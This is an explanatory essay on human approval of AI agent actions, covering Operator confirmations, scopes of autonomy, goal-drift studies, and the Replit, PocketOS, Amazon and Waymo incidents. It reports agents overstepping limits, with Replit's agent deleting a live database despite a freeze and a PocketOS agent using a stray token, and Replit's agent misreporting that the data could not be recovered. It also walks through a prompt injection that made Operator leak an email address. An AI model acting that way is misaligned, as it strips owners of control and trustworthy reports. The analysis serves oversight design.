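OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. If Operator asks for confirmation on 92% of its mistakes, users would have to catch about 98% of those to achieve that reduction. The testers who approved Claude Code's commands caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones. If Operator's users caught mistakes at the same rate, confirmations would stop about 13% of all mistakes.

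The real figure is probably somewhere in between. A shopper needs no expertise to spot the wrong shoes in the basket, and may be asked only one such question in a day. Most of Operator's serious errors were similarly easy to spot, provided the question showed the relevant detail. OpenAI's recall score counts a question as a success whether or not it shows that detail. For example, "I've drafted the reminder. Should I save it?" gives the user nothing to check, while "Remind you to take your tablets on Thursday 14 March?" lets them spot a wrong date.

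The AI Agent Index's entry *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the agent could ask for feedback and, in some cases, continue if the user didn't answer. That is reasonable for a question about which colour to search for first. But for anything on the list of consequential actions, the agent has to treat silence as a refusal. Otherwise, the people least able to supervise it will approve the most actions by default.

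### Harm before the final step

A list also works only if the harm comes at a step somebody thought to include. Rehberger showed in early 2025 how an attacker could get around such a list with a prompt injection, which hides instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page. Following the instructions, Operator opened the user's account on the forum Hacker News, copied the private email address there and typed it into a text box on another page. That page sent the attacker each character as Operator typed it. There was no "submit" button to press, so Operator never reached a final step that would have required approval.

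OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injections that had worked on earlier versions. The agent fell for 62% of them without safeguards and 23% with its training and other measures in place. OpenAI reviewed the injections that still worked and judged only one truly concerning, and a separate program that watched the screen for suspicious activity caught that one. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched off, so that an attacker couldn't extract it.

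A prompt injection changes the purpose of the agent's work. In Rehberger's attack, Operator opened a web page, read it and typed into a box, as it did every day for its users, but it did so for the attacker. A list of action types doesn't cover a change of purpose.

### Agents that keep working

OpenAI's newer agents work for longer and start more tasks themselves. ChatGPT Work, released in July 2026, can run tasks on a schedule or when something changes, and OpenAI's release notes (*ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*, 2026) say users can "approve important actions as it works". In September, OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents that each have their own computer. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says a dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, a feature OpenAI had disabled for ChatGPT agent, and makes progress between conversations. The user chooses what the dot may do alone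 and can pause it at any time.

According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users can write Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts. The rules let users make part of the decision at setup rather than when the agent is about to act. Operator's confirmations depended mostly on the agent recognising that it should ask, which it failed to do in about one in 12 cases. A separate check can catch some such failures, as Claude Code's classifier does.

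Purchases still need approval each time. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay with a substitute for the user's card number. According to OpenAI's *Release Notes* (2026), the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card before the dot pays, then authorises the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. This gives the user a better picture than a bare "Proceed?" because it includes most of the facts a shopper needs to spot a mistake. It doesn't show the consequences of approving, such as whether the hotel will refund a cancelled booking.

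OpenAI plans to loosen this. It expects users to delegate more over time, as Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. The formula for when a review is worthwhile shows why that could make sense. Suppose a question takes 15 seconds of someone's time, worth 25 cents, and the person catches half of the errors. If the agent gets 5% of purchases wrong, asking is worthwhile whenever a mistake would cost more than $10. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, asking is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than $500. A spending limit would then work better than a rule to always ask before a purchase, which would waste a lot of people's time.

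A spending limit is already part of a scope of autonomy, and companies have a practical reason to write the rest soon. Dots became available by default in eligible ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces on November 18, 2026, unless an administrator opted out, so a company that did nothing may now have an agent for every employee. Each employee can approve what their dot does, but the approval counts only if the employee has the authority to make that decision. Sending a question about the hotel contract to the clerk at the linen supplier doesn't make the clerk the contract's owner.

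### What a scope of autonomy contains

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that an agent with incomplete instructions is "expected to fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". An agent that asked about every missing detail would be useless, but it is difficult to tell which gaps are details the agent can fill in and which are decisions its owner should make.

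OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask about those. For work with a lot of autonomy, it also requires the agent and the user, or another authorised person, to share an understanding of the scope, which covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the points at which it must pause. Side effects include money and time spent, data exposed, and changes to computer systems. A scope can approve a range of behaviour in advance, such as spending up to a fixed amount each month on computing. It should normally have an end date or another mechanism that stops the work unless somebody renews it. If going beyond the scope would be useful, the agent must pause and ask.

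OpenAI revised the document on August 18, 2026. The main changes it listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and clarity about what a model can do; none concerns autonomy.

A scope can be short. A user agrees to one by approving a detailed plan, or by using a product whose interface makes its limits obvious. Companies are most likely to forget the scope's end date. An agent with permission to "keep the supplier list current" may still be working on it after the person who gave the permission has left, leaving no owner to receive its questions.

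### The customer list

Suppose a sales assistant at the linen supplier asks an agent to tidy the customer list by merging duplicates, correcting addresses and filling in missing postcodes. To tell whether "Grand Hotel" and "Grand Hotel Ltd" are the same customer, the agent opens their order histories. It finds that some customers kept ordering the same amount after past price rises while others cut back. With another hour of work, it could rank all 4,000 customers by how large a price rise they would probably accept.

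The two ways of stopping an agent give very different results here. The middle column applies the list from Operator's system prompt.

| Step | List of action types | Scope: "tidy the customer list" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read order histories to identify duplicates | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Merge the duplicates | Ask, because this edits data | Go ahead |
| Rank customers for price rises | Go ahead | Ask, because this isn't part of tidying |
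| Email customers their new prices | Ask, because this sends messages | Ask |

Under the list, the agent could rank customers without stopping, even though nobody requested the ranking, because it involves only reading, calculating and saving a file, none of which affects anything outside the company. The agent would have to stop only when it was about to email the new prices, which is work the assistant did request. By then the ranking would exist and might be circulating among the sales staff.

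The limit on sub-goals stops the agent earlier. Reading order histories is a permitted sub-goal because the agent can't reliably merge duplicates without it, but the ranking wouldn't make the list any tidier. A useful test is whether skipping the step would make the agent do the assigned task less well. Some cases are still unclear. Marking customers who haven't ordered for five years could be part of tidying or the first step towards closing their accounts, so the agent should ask there as well, or leave the accounts unmarked and mention them at the end.

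What the agent asks matters too. "Shall I also analyse pricing?" invites a quick yes from an assistant who may have no say over prices. A better message would be:

> I merged the duplicates and corrected the addresses. The order histories could show which customers would accept a price rise. I haven't done that analysis, because it would use the records for pricing and you asked me to tidy the list. Who decides whether the company may use the order histories this way?

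In this message, the agent finishes the approved work before asking its question, so the assistant isn't held up. It makes clear that the analysis is optional and states what would change. It also tries to find the right owner, who is probably the sales director. The director may know that the company has promised a hotel chain stable prices, or that the customers gave their details only for deliveries. Using personal data for a new purpose can also have legal consequences, which the agent shouldn't be the one to judge.

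If the question is whether the data should be used for this purpose at all, the agent has to ask it before making the ranking, even though the ranking takes little work and someone could delete the file. The analysts who worked with Anthropic's coding agent usually chose whichever option it favoured. A director who opens a finished table of 4,000 customers, sorted by how much more they would pay, is no longer deciding from a neutral starting point whether to price that way.

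OpenAI sells its agents partly on their initiative, so situations like this will become common. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television the user recently bought, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Nobody asked the dot to look, but the purchase is the user's own and the refund would go to the user, so it's hard to see who would object to the research. The customer list, by contrast, describes other people, and the analysis would be used to charge them more.

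A company can make the boundary clearer by stating the purpose in the instruction, for example, "This list is for deliveries. Don't use it for pricing or advertising." An address or an order history doesn't show what the owner meant it to be used for.

### When an agent drifts from its goal

The agent in this example is still working from its instructions when it finds the new opportunity. On long tasks, agents can also drift from a goal gradually. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by having agents trade stocks in a simulated market. Each agent's instructions gave it a goal, and the simulation then pressured it to pursue a competing one. For example, profit might compete with reducing carbon emissions. In some runs, the pressure came from messages. In others, the agent first had to pursue a different goal as a means to its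 main one, and the study tested whether it would switch back.

They calculated a drift score by comparing each agent's choices with a neutral baseline. The score covered both what the agent did for the wrong goal and what it failed to do for the right one, such as selling certain investments. Failures of the second kind are a particular problem for approval prompts because an agent that does nothing proposes no action for a reviewer to refuse.

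All the agents drifted from their goals to some extent, and more so when the task was long, required them to adapt, and included deliberate pressure. Models differed widely. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words) in the hardest setting. Further tests suggested that agents probably drifted because, as the record of their own work grew longer, they became more inclined to continue the patterns in it, even when their instructions called for something else.

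Those models date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models in the same trading simulation and found that they mostly kept to their goals, even under pressure. But when a newer model took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, and received the record of that agent's work, it often drifted too. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this. A model's general tendency to put its system instructions first did not reliably predict whether it would resist.

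This matters to companies because agents often continue work that another agent began. A company might use a cheap model for routine steps and a stronger one for hard steps, or replace a model halfway through a project. If the first agent had begun ranking customers, the second would find a half-finished ranking and could easily assume it was part of the job.

This evidence is limited because drift is easier to measure in a trading simulation, where every choice has a price, and the pressure was stronger than in most office work. Drift also doesn't necessarily get steadily worse. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found that it tended to level off in long conversations and that simple reminders of the goal reduced it.

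### Can a drifted agent notice that it should ask?

A scope of autonomy depends on the agent comparing its next step with its instructions. If drift comes from following the pattern of recent steps, the agent gets that comparison wrong. An agent that has spent the last 200 steps on pricing will probably see step 201 as a continuation of that work. It might also be confident, in which case a rule that triggers a handoff when confidence is low wouldn't help.

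The trading experiments don't show whether an agent would ask its owner before trading for the wrong goal, because they measured only what the agents bought and sold. A direct test would let the agent ask its owner a question at any time, and count how often it asked before its first such trade. An agent that asked only after several of these trades would still be useful, since someone could then correct it, but one that never asked would need an outside check.

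Until somebody runs that test, it's safer to assume that an agent that has drifted often won't notice. Software can easily insert the original instruction at fixed intervals, so the agent doesn't have to look for it. A second model can compare recent actions with the scope. The results on inherited drift suggest giving that model the scope and a plain list of actions, without the first agent's reasons for them. Claude Code's classifier already works without the agent's explanations, for a related reason. Neither remedy works if the scope is so vague that pricing could count as tidying.

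The owner can set a limit, such as two hours or 500 records, after which the agent must stop, report, and get new approval before continuing. The limit applies even if the agent doesn't detect that its work has drifted from the original instruction. The agent's report should show that instruction beside a summary of what the agent did, so that the owner can compare them.

### Failing instead of finding a way around

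Even an agent that has been told its limits may try to get around them when they prevent it from finishing. Suppose the agent tidying the list needs billing records to resolve the last 40 duplicates, but the company has denied it access. It then finds an old copy of them in a shared folder. Opening a shared file isn't on any list of consequential actions, and resolving duplicates is clearly within the agent's scope.

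Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule, so the agent should leave the 40 duplicates alone. Under OpenAI's approach to scope, the agent would pause and request access, which is better if somebody is there to reply. The two rules fit together because Microsoft's determines what the agent does if nobody answers or the answer is no.

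Under the draft's rule, some work will go unfinished because of restrictions that nobody meant to apply. The rule also helps only when the agent recognises that a restriction exists. Denied access is a clear sign of one, but the sales director may be the only person who knows that the data is meant for deliveries. The agent also has to report what it couldn't do. If it lists the 40 duplicates and explains that it lacked access, the owner can grant access, resolve them by hand or decide that they don't matter. If it reports only that the list is tidy, the company may send 40 customers two invoices each.

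## Amazon and Replit: sign-off before changes to live systems

An agent may disobey a clear restriction. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the subscription-software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, an online service whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-English requests. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

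Lemkin had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them, according to the San Francisco news site SFist (2025). He already had reason to doubt that his instructions worked. In his post announcing the deletion, quoted in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, he wrote that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes".

The agent then misinformed him about the damage. By Lemkin's account, it made up reports and user data and told him he couldn't recover the database. He seems to have believed this at first, although The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. The software engineer Jack Vanlightly recounts on his blog that Lemkin eventually tried the rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back.

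When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked". That is weak evidence about why the deletion happened, because the agent had just been wrong about the rollback. After a failure, the owner needs to get the logs and the list of backups from a source other than the agent.

Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company's fixes included safer rollbacks and separate databases for test and live data. Separating the databases matters more, because an agent that can reach only a test copy can't delete live data, even if it ignores every instruction.

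### Being told and being stopped

A model receives an instruction as text alongside the rest of its input. Training makes the model likely to follow the instruction, but not certain to. If an agent complies with a freeze 99.9% of the time and has 50 chances a day to break it, there is a 78% chance that it will break the freeze at least once in 30 days.

An enforced limit is built into separate software, which blocks a forbidden action whatever the agent has concluded. Most rules a company gives a coding agent could take either form.

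| Rule | As an instruction | As an enforced limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the live database alone | "Don't touch production" | The agent's account can open only a test copy |
| Show changes first | "Always ask before you edit" | Changes wait in a queue that only the owner's login can release |
| Keep the backups | "Never delete backups" | Backups are in a separate account that the agent has no key to |

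However, the limit has to cover every route to live systems. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental companies. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes how the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the company's hosting provider. The staging environment was supposed to keep the agent away from live data, but a file there, unrelated to the task, contained an access token (a kind of digital key) that let the agent delete the volume. Thirty hours later, the founder was still working to restore service.

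Enforced limits can also block changes that should be made. Sometimes engineers should delete a database, and they couldn't if the software always blocked deletion. Sign-off avoids this problem by keeping the limit in place but letting a named person lift it for one change.

### Amazon in December

Amazon has had two public disputes about whether its safeguards of this kind were adequate. The first concerned Kiro, its own coding agent. In mid-December 2025, some customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, could not use Cost Explorer, which shows them what they are spending. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that the interruption had lasted 13 hours, citing sources whom GeekWire described as four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the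 report as quoted by Reuters.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said someone had misconfigured a role, which is the set of permissions attached to an account, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said that the interruption was brief and affected one service in one region, and that it had received no customer inquiries about it. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The Financial Times had also mentioned a second AWS incident. Amazon called that claim entirely false, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event happened outside AWS, elsewhere in the company.

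The two explanations of the December interruption are compatible, because an agent can choose a drastic repair that its role wrongly permits. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But in the formula for when a review is worthwhile, permissions mostly determine *L*, the possible loss, while who holds them affects *p*, the chance of a wrong action. An engineer asked to fix a cost report would probably hesitate before deleting the live system it runs on. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. It could settle that question by publishing error rates for comparable changes made with and without the tools.

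Kiro asks for approval by default, so either someone approved deleting the environment, or someone had already turned off the approval prompt or given a broad approval. In the first case the company needs a better reviewer or a better prompt, and in the second it needs a check that one engineer can't disable.

Amazon responded with several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. A colleague who checks the permissions before an engineer receives them could catch a misconfigured role. That check wouldn't do much to prevent a bad change made with correct permissions, unless a colleague also reviews the change.

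### The sign-off rule that Amazon says it doesn't have

The second dispute began in March 2026, after four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in one week. In the worst, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises Financial Times reporting that a document prepared for an internal meeting afterwards listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting.

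The newspaper also reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's technology, had written that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes both the reported rule and Amazon's response that it requires no such sign-off.

In a public correction, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false, and noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims.

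But other reports, based on internal documents, describe a different kind of extra approval. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary rules for roughly 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a summary of Business Insider's reporting, states that engineers had to document changes more thoroughly and get additional approvals. It also lists bypassed authorisation requirements among the causes of the incidents.

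The denial and these documents can both be accurate if the approvals depended on which system an engineer was changing rather than whether AI had helped. That is the most likely reading, though Treadwell may have proposed the narrower rule and the company may have dropped it. The safest conclusion is that Amazon tightened approvals on its most critical retail systems for a while, but a standing rule about AI-assisted changes is unconfirmed.

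It would also be better to base the rule on which system a change affects, because everybody can see whether a change touches payments. It is harder to see whether a change is "AI-assisted". An engineer who asks an agent a question and then types the change by hand may not think of it as AI-assisted, and something like that seems to have happened with the outdated wiki. An "AI-assisted" rule also covers too much, since a harmless correction to a help page would need a senior signature if an agent drafted it.

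### What has to stand behind a signature

Whichever rule a company chooses, the person who signs has to be able to refuse, which privacy laws in several places also require for some decisions about people. An engineer can't really refuse if they can only ask for clearer comments in the code, or if a launch date always overrides their refusals. The way a company measures engineers' work can also discourage refusals. In an October 2026 memo to Amazon's engineers, published with an introduction by Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, senior engineers admit that some teams have used measures such as AI adoption and the number of code changes and reviews. They call these measures deeply flawed, although they have found that they correlate well with results, and prefer to judge people by long-term outcomes. If a company rewards engineers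 for the number of reviews they complete, a reviewer has a strong reason to approve a change rather than spend an hour explaining a refusal.

The signer also has to know the system. Seniority is a rough substitute at best, because a senior engineer from payments may know less about the pricing service than the junior who works on it daily. In the wiki incident, anyone who knew that the page was out of date would have been a useful reviewer. The agent can supply some of what a reviewer lacks in its request. For a deletion, it should state whether the system is live, who uses it, how long rebuilding will take, and when somebody last restored it successfully from a backup. It should also name any less drastic repair it considered.

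Reviewers' time is harder to supply. Amazon cut roughly 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. The Financial Times noted in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that several Amazon engineers had said job cuts left their units with more urgent incidents each day. Roytburg also cites ActivTrak, a maker of workplace-monitoring software, whose analysis of 164,000 workers found that focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9% after people adopted AI tools. This evidence doesn't show that tired reviewers caused Amazon's outages, but it does suggest that a company introducing sign-off should check whose time the reviews will take.

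Suppose a senior engineer signs off changes from eight colleagues, who each produce six a day, and a proper review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing all 48 would take 12 hours. If the engineer has two hours, they can review eight changes properly or spend two and a half minutes on each of the 48. Without a cap, most people will drift towards the shorter reviews, because colleagues complain about queues but not about quick approvals. With a cap of eight reviews a day, the company has to decide which changes to review (those with the highest *p* × *L*) and how to handle the rest. Automated tests and spot checks can cover many of them. If a ninth change affects the payments system, it should wait until the next day or go to another qualified person.

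Agents make the cap more urgent. *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) profiles the Kiro team. At the ratio in the title, if each agent needed one signature an hour, the engineer would get a request every 72 seconds. No one can run a team that way, so the human decisions have to move to planning and design, where the team's director of engineering says they are going.

### Leaving one decision for the engineer

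Another Amazon team has reduced what its engineers need to approve by limiting what the agent can do. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team that runs Kiro's servers uses an agent to investigate alarms. The agent can read logs and settings in the team's AWS accounts but can't change anything in them. Reading makes up 96.9% of its tool calls, so it can do nearly all of the investigation without asking for approval, and the team can put controls on the rest.

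In one case, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's responses were stalling. Within 14 minutes, the agent had posted a diagnosis that named two possible causes, explained why it had ruled out the others, and recommended what to do next. It linked each claim to the query that produced it. The engineer on call read the diagnosis and typed one sentence to choose the next step.

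This is a much better handoff than a bare request to approve a command, because the engineer gets one question and the evidence to check any claim that looks odd. But the account is a success story from a team whose company sells Kiro. A finished brief may also lead a tired engineer to accept the agent's list of causes without wondering what is missing. The analysts in Anthropic's trial adopted their agent's preferences under easier conditions than these. A link to the evidence doesn't help if the evidence is an outdated wiki page, so the brief should give the date of any document it relies on.

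### When the owner had no control

A company can skip all of this and still have a named approver for every change. That person can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone" in 2019. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. An article on AIhub argues that these people also quietly correct errors before any harm occurs, and the AI gets the credit for being reliable. If that's right, companies will underestimate their reviewers' contribution unless they record the errors those reviewers catch.

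SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes an interview study of 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly used AI that supports or makes decisions. In some jobs, the software made the decision, such as whether to grant a loan, and the worker had to explain it. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," one said. These workers answered for decisions they couldn't change and often couldn't fully explain. The researchers chose the 16 as contrasting cases, so the study doesn't show how common such jobs are.

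The same article reports on a September 2026 survey in which MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." Of the 29 experts who responded, 72% agreed, 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company Instalily.ai, said that calling an agent an autonomous decision maker allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed with the survey statement, arguing that such governance doesn't necessarily fail. Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo thought treating agents this way might be fine outside high-stakes decisions.

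The statement doesn't settle who should answer for an agent's work, and the organisers' two recommendations are in tension. The first is that companies should name a human accountable for every decision, because courts, regulators and boards need someone to hold responsible. The second is that they should "govern the system, not the agent", so that the developers, the company that deploys the agent and the people who decided what it would do share responsibility. As SmarterArticles points out, naming someone is much easier than governing a system well, so a busy company may only name someone.

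MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* proposes that companies reconstruct the full story behind a failure and distribute ownership across teams, instead of looking for one responsible person. This is a good way to find out what went wrong, but it is less useful beforehand, when an agent is waiting for permission to delete something and one person has to say yes or no. When teams share responsibility, each may also expect another to object. In *Don't Blame the Bot*, the blogger Rod Trent (2026) argues that people have to answer for what an agent does because it can't be fired or explain itself to a regulator.

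The objection is strongest when a company names the wrong person, which companies can help prevent. Whoever signs off on a change should answer for approving it if they had the authority, knowledge and time to refuse, but not for permissions that somebody else set. If an engineer's role allows an agent to delete a live system by mistake, the person who controls access is more accountable than the engineer. Amazon's two statements differ on where responsibility lies. In the first, Amazon blames "user error" for the December interruption, although the user may not have misconfigured the role. In the second, it concedes that its own systems let one team's mistake do more damage than they should have.

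Replit was the one in a position to keep its agent away from customers' live databases by default. Lemkin perhaps should have stopped using the agent before the deletion, since he knew it was ignoring his freezes, but his instructions were the only control he had described using.

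## Waymo: questions to remote staff in unfamiliar conditions

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, runs cars with nobody at the wheel. When a car's software can't interpret a situation, it can send a question to a person in a distant office. Waymo calls these people "remote assistance agents", but here the car is the closest thing to an AI agent, and its question is a handoff. The agents that deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS made no such handoff before acting. In December 2025, so many Waymo cars sent questions at once that the staff couldn't keep up. In January 2026, a car correctly stopped for a school bus, sent a question about it, and got a wrong answer.

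### How a car asks

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with traffic cones in an unusual pattern. The car sends a remote worker a question about which lane the cones close. The worker can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and look at a 3D picture of what the car has detected around it. Depending on the problem, the worker can answer a question, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path.

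No remote worker watches a car for its whole trip. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that each question goes to a pool of staff, and software matches it with someone certified for that type of request. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the worker then returns to the pool. The car usually resolves the question itself before anyone replies. It may also send a question as an extra check when it could confidently proceed without an answer.

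Waymo says that the car makes the decision and can reject the worker's advice. In the letter, McNamara cites a video in which a worker suggests a path and the car waits because it has detected a cyclist about to cross that path. McNamara also writes that Waymo has never used remote driving. The company has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February, it had used this only in training.

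Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, doubts that the line between advising and driving is so clear. His *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* argues that supplying "one additional input" is enough to make someone a driver. That matters for liability, but safety depends more on whether the car can detect a wrong answer. The car can check a suggested path against its sensor data, as it did with the cyclist, but it has much less to check an answer against when the question is about a fact that its own software couldn't establish.

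### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) disclosed that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one person for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. A more experienced team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions and deals with the police. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American office, and 250 milliseconds between a car and an office abroad.

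Senator Edward J. Markey sent questions to seven companies that run self-driving vehicles. All seven refused to say how often their vehicles get help from a person, according to his office's report on their answers, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive.

The staffing figures give only a loose upper limit on how many questions remote staff answer. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people working without a pause could answer about 1.4 million questions a week. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so that would be about one answer for every three miles. The true rate could be far lower. Markey also asked how often a person's input changes what the car was going to do, and Waymo withheld that as well. That figure would be more useful, because a question that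 almost never changes the outcome is probably not worth the wait.

The senator's report also raises concerns about staff abroad, who hold Philippine driving licences, and about signal delays. Waymo says it trains these workers on local road rules. The delays seem less important than the report suggests. It cites research on steering vehicles remotely, and it acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote advice dangerous. When a worker needs several seconds to look at a video and answer, another tenth of a second makes little difference, while a staff shortage can add many minutes.

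### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog left cars waiting in streets that were already congested.

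More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled for two minutes or longer, according to *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on a city hearing by the local public broadcaster KQED. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, the trade magazine Mass Transit (2026) reported. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

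The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) lists at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services by delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo eventually suspended the service. Its crews and tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars, and first responders moved two.

In January, a Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Even three instances can be serious, because a 40-minute delay to an ambulance could easily be fatal.

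Waymo says its cars crossed the 7,000 dark signals without incident. If so, the check caused the harm, not the driving. The formula for when a review is worthwhile includes delay in *c*, the cost of the review. On most days *c* was a few seconds of a passenger's time, but in the blackout it included the delay to the ambulance.

### Why staffing for the average fails

An invented example shows how a queue like this forms. Suppose a city has 1,000 cars and 14 remote staff, and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the staff can answer 28 questions a minute. On an ordinary evening, each car needs an answer after every 50 minutes of driving. That makes about 20 questions a minute, and most cars get a reply immediately. Then the power fails, and each car needs an answer after every ten minutes of driving.

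| | Ordinary evening | Blackout | Blackout, twice the staff | Blackout, cars ask less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving time between questions | 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Staff on duty | 14 | 14 | 28 | 14 |
| Answers possible per minute | 28 | 28 | 56 | 28 |
| Cars stopped at any moment | about 10 | about 720 | about 440 | about 16 |
| Average wait before someone responds | about 1 second | 25 minutes | 7 minutes | about 10 seconds |

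In the blackout, the staff release 28 cars a minute, and each drives for ten minutes before it stops and sends another question. So only 280 cars can be moving at once, and the other 720 are stopped in the road, waiting for a 30-second answer. About 460 cars would already be stopped ten minutes after the power failed.

Fourteen people are enough on an ordinary evening because the cars' questions are unrelated. Oddly placed cones on one street don't make a car across town more likely to send a question, so a burst of questions soon passes. In a blackout, every car sends the same question at once. Doubling the staff would still leave 440 cars stopped. Keeping up would take about 50 people, most of whom would have nothing to do on other evenings.

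At the hearing in March, Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said the company analyses demand in detail and can add remote staff to match. That works for predictable demand, such as on a Saturday night or during a football match, but in a sudden event the extra staff have to be at their desks within minutes.

The example also leaves out how a queue can get worse by itself. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. The order of the answers matters in a jam like that, because the car at the back can't move until the car in front does. Smith has also seen requests sorted and assigned poorly elsewhere in the industry, and warns that this can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone would. If staff answered strictly in order of arrival, a car blocking a fire engine would wait its 25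 minutes behind cars that were blocking nobody. Waymo told the hearing that it was creating a triage system.

Companies with office agents can run into the same problem. Suppose a port closes and 300 agents, each handling one shipment, all ask the same logistics manager whether to reroute. The manager has one decision to make but receives 300 approval prompts, and will probably approve most of them without reading them. A better system would detect that the questions share a cause, hold them, and send the manager a single question about the port.

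### Letting the cars ask less

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of questions. It described the confirmation requests as a precaution from its early deployment, and said it was giving the whole fleet information about power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the invented example, cutting the questions to a quarter reduces stopped cars from 720 to about 16 without new staff.

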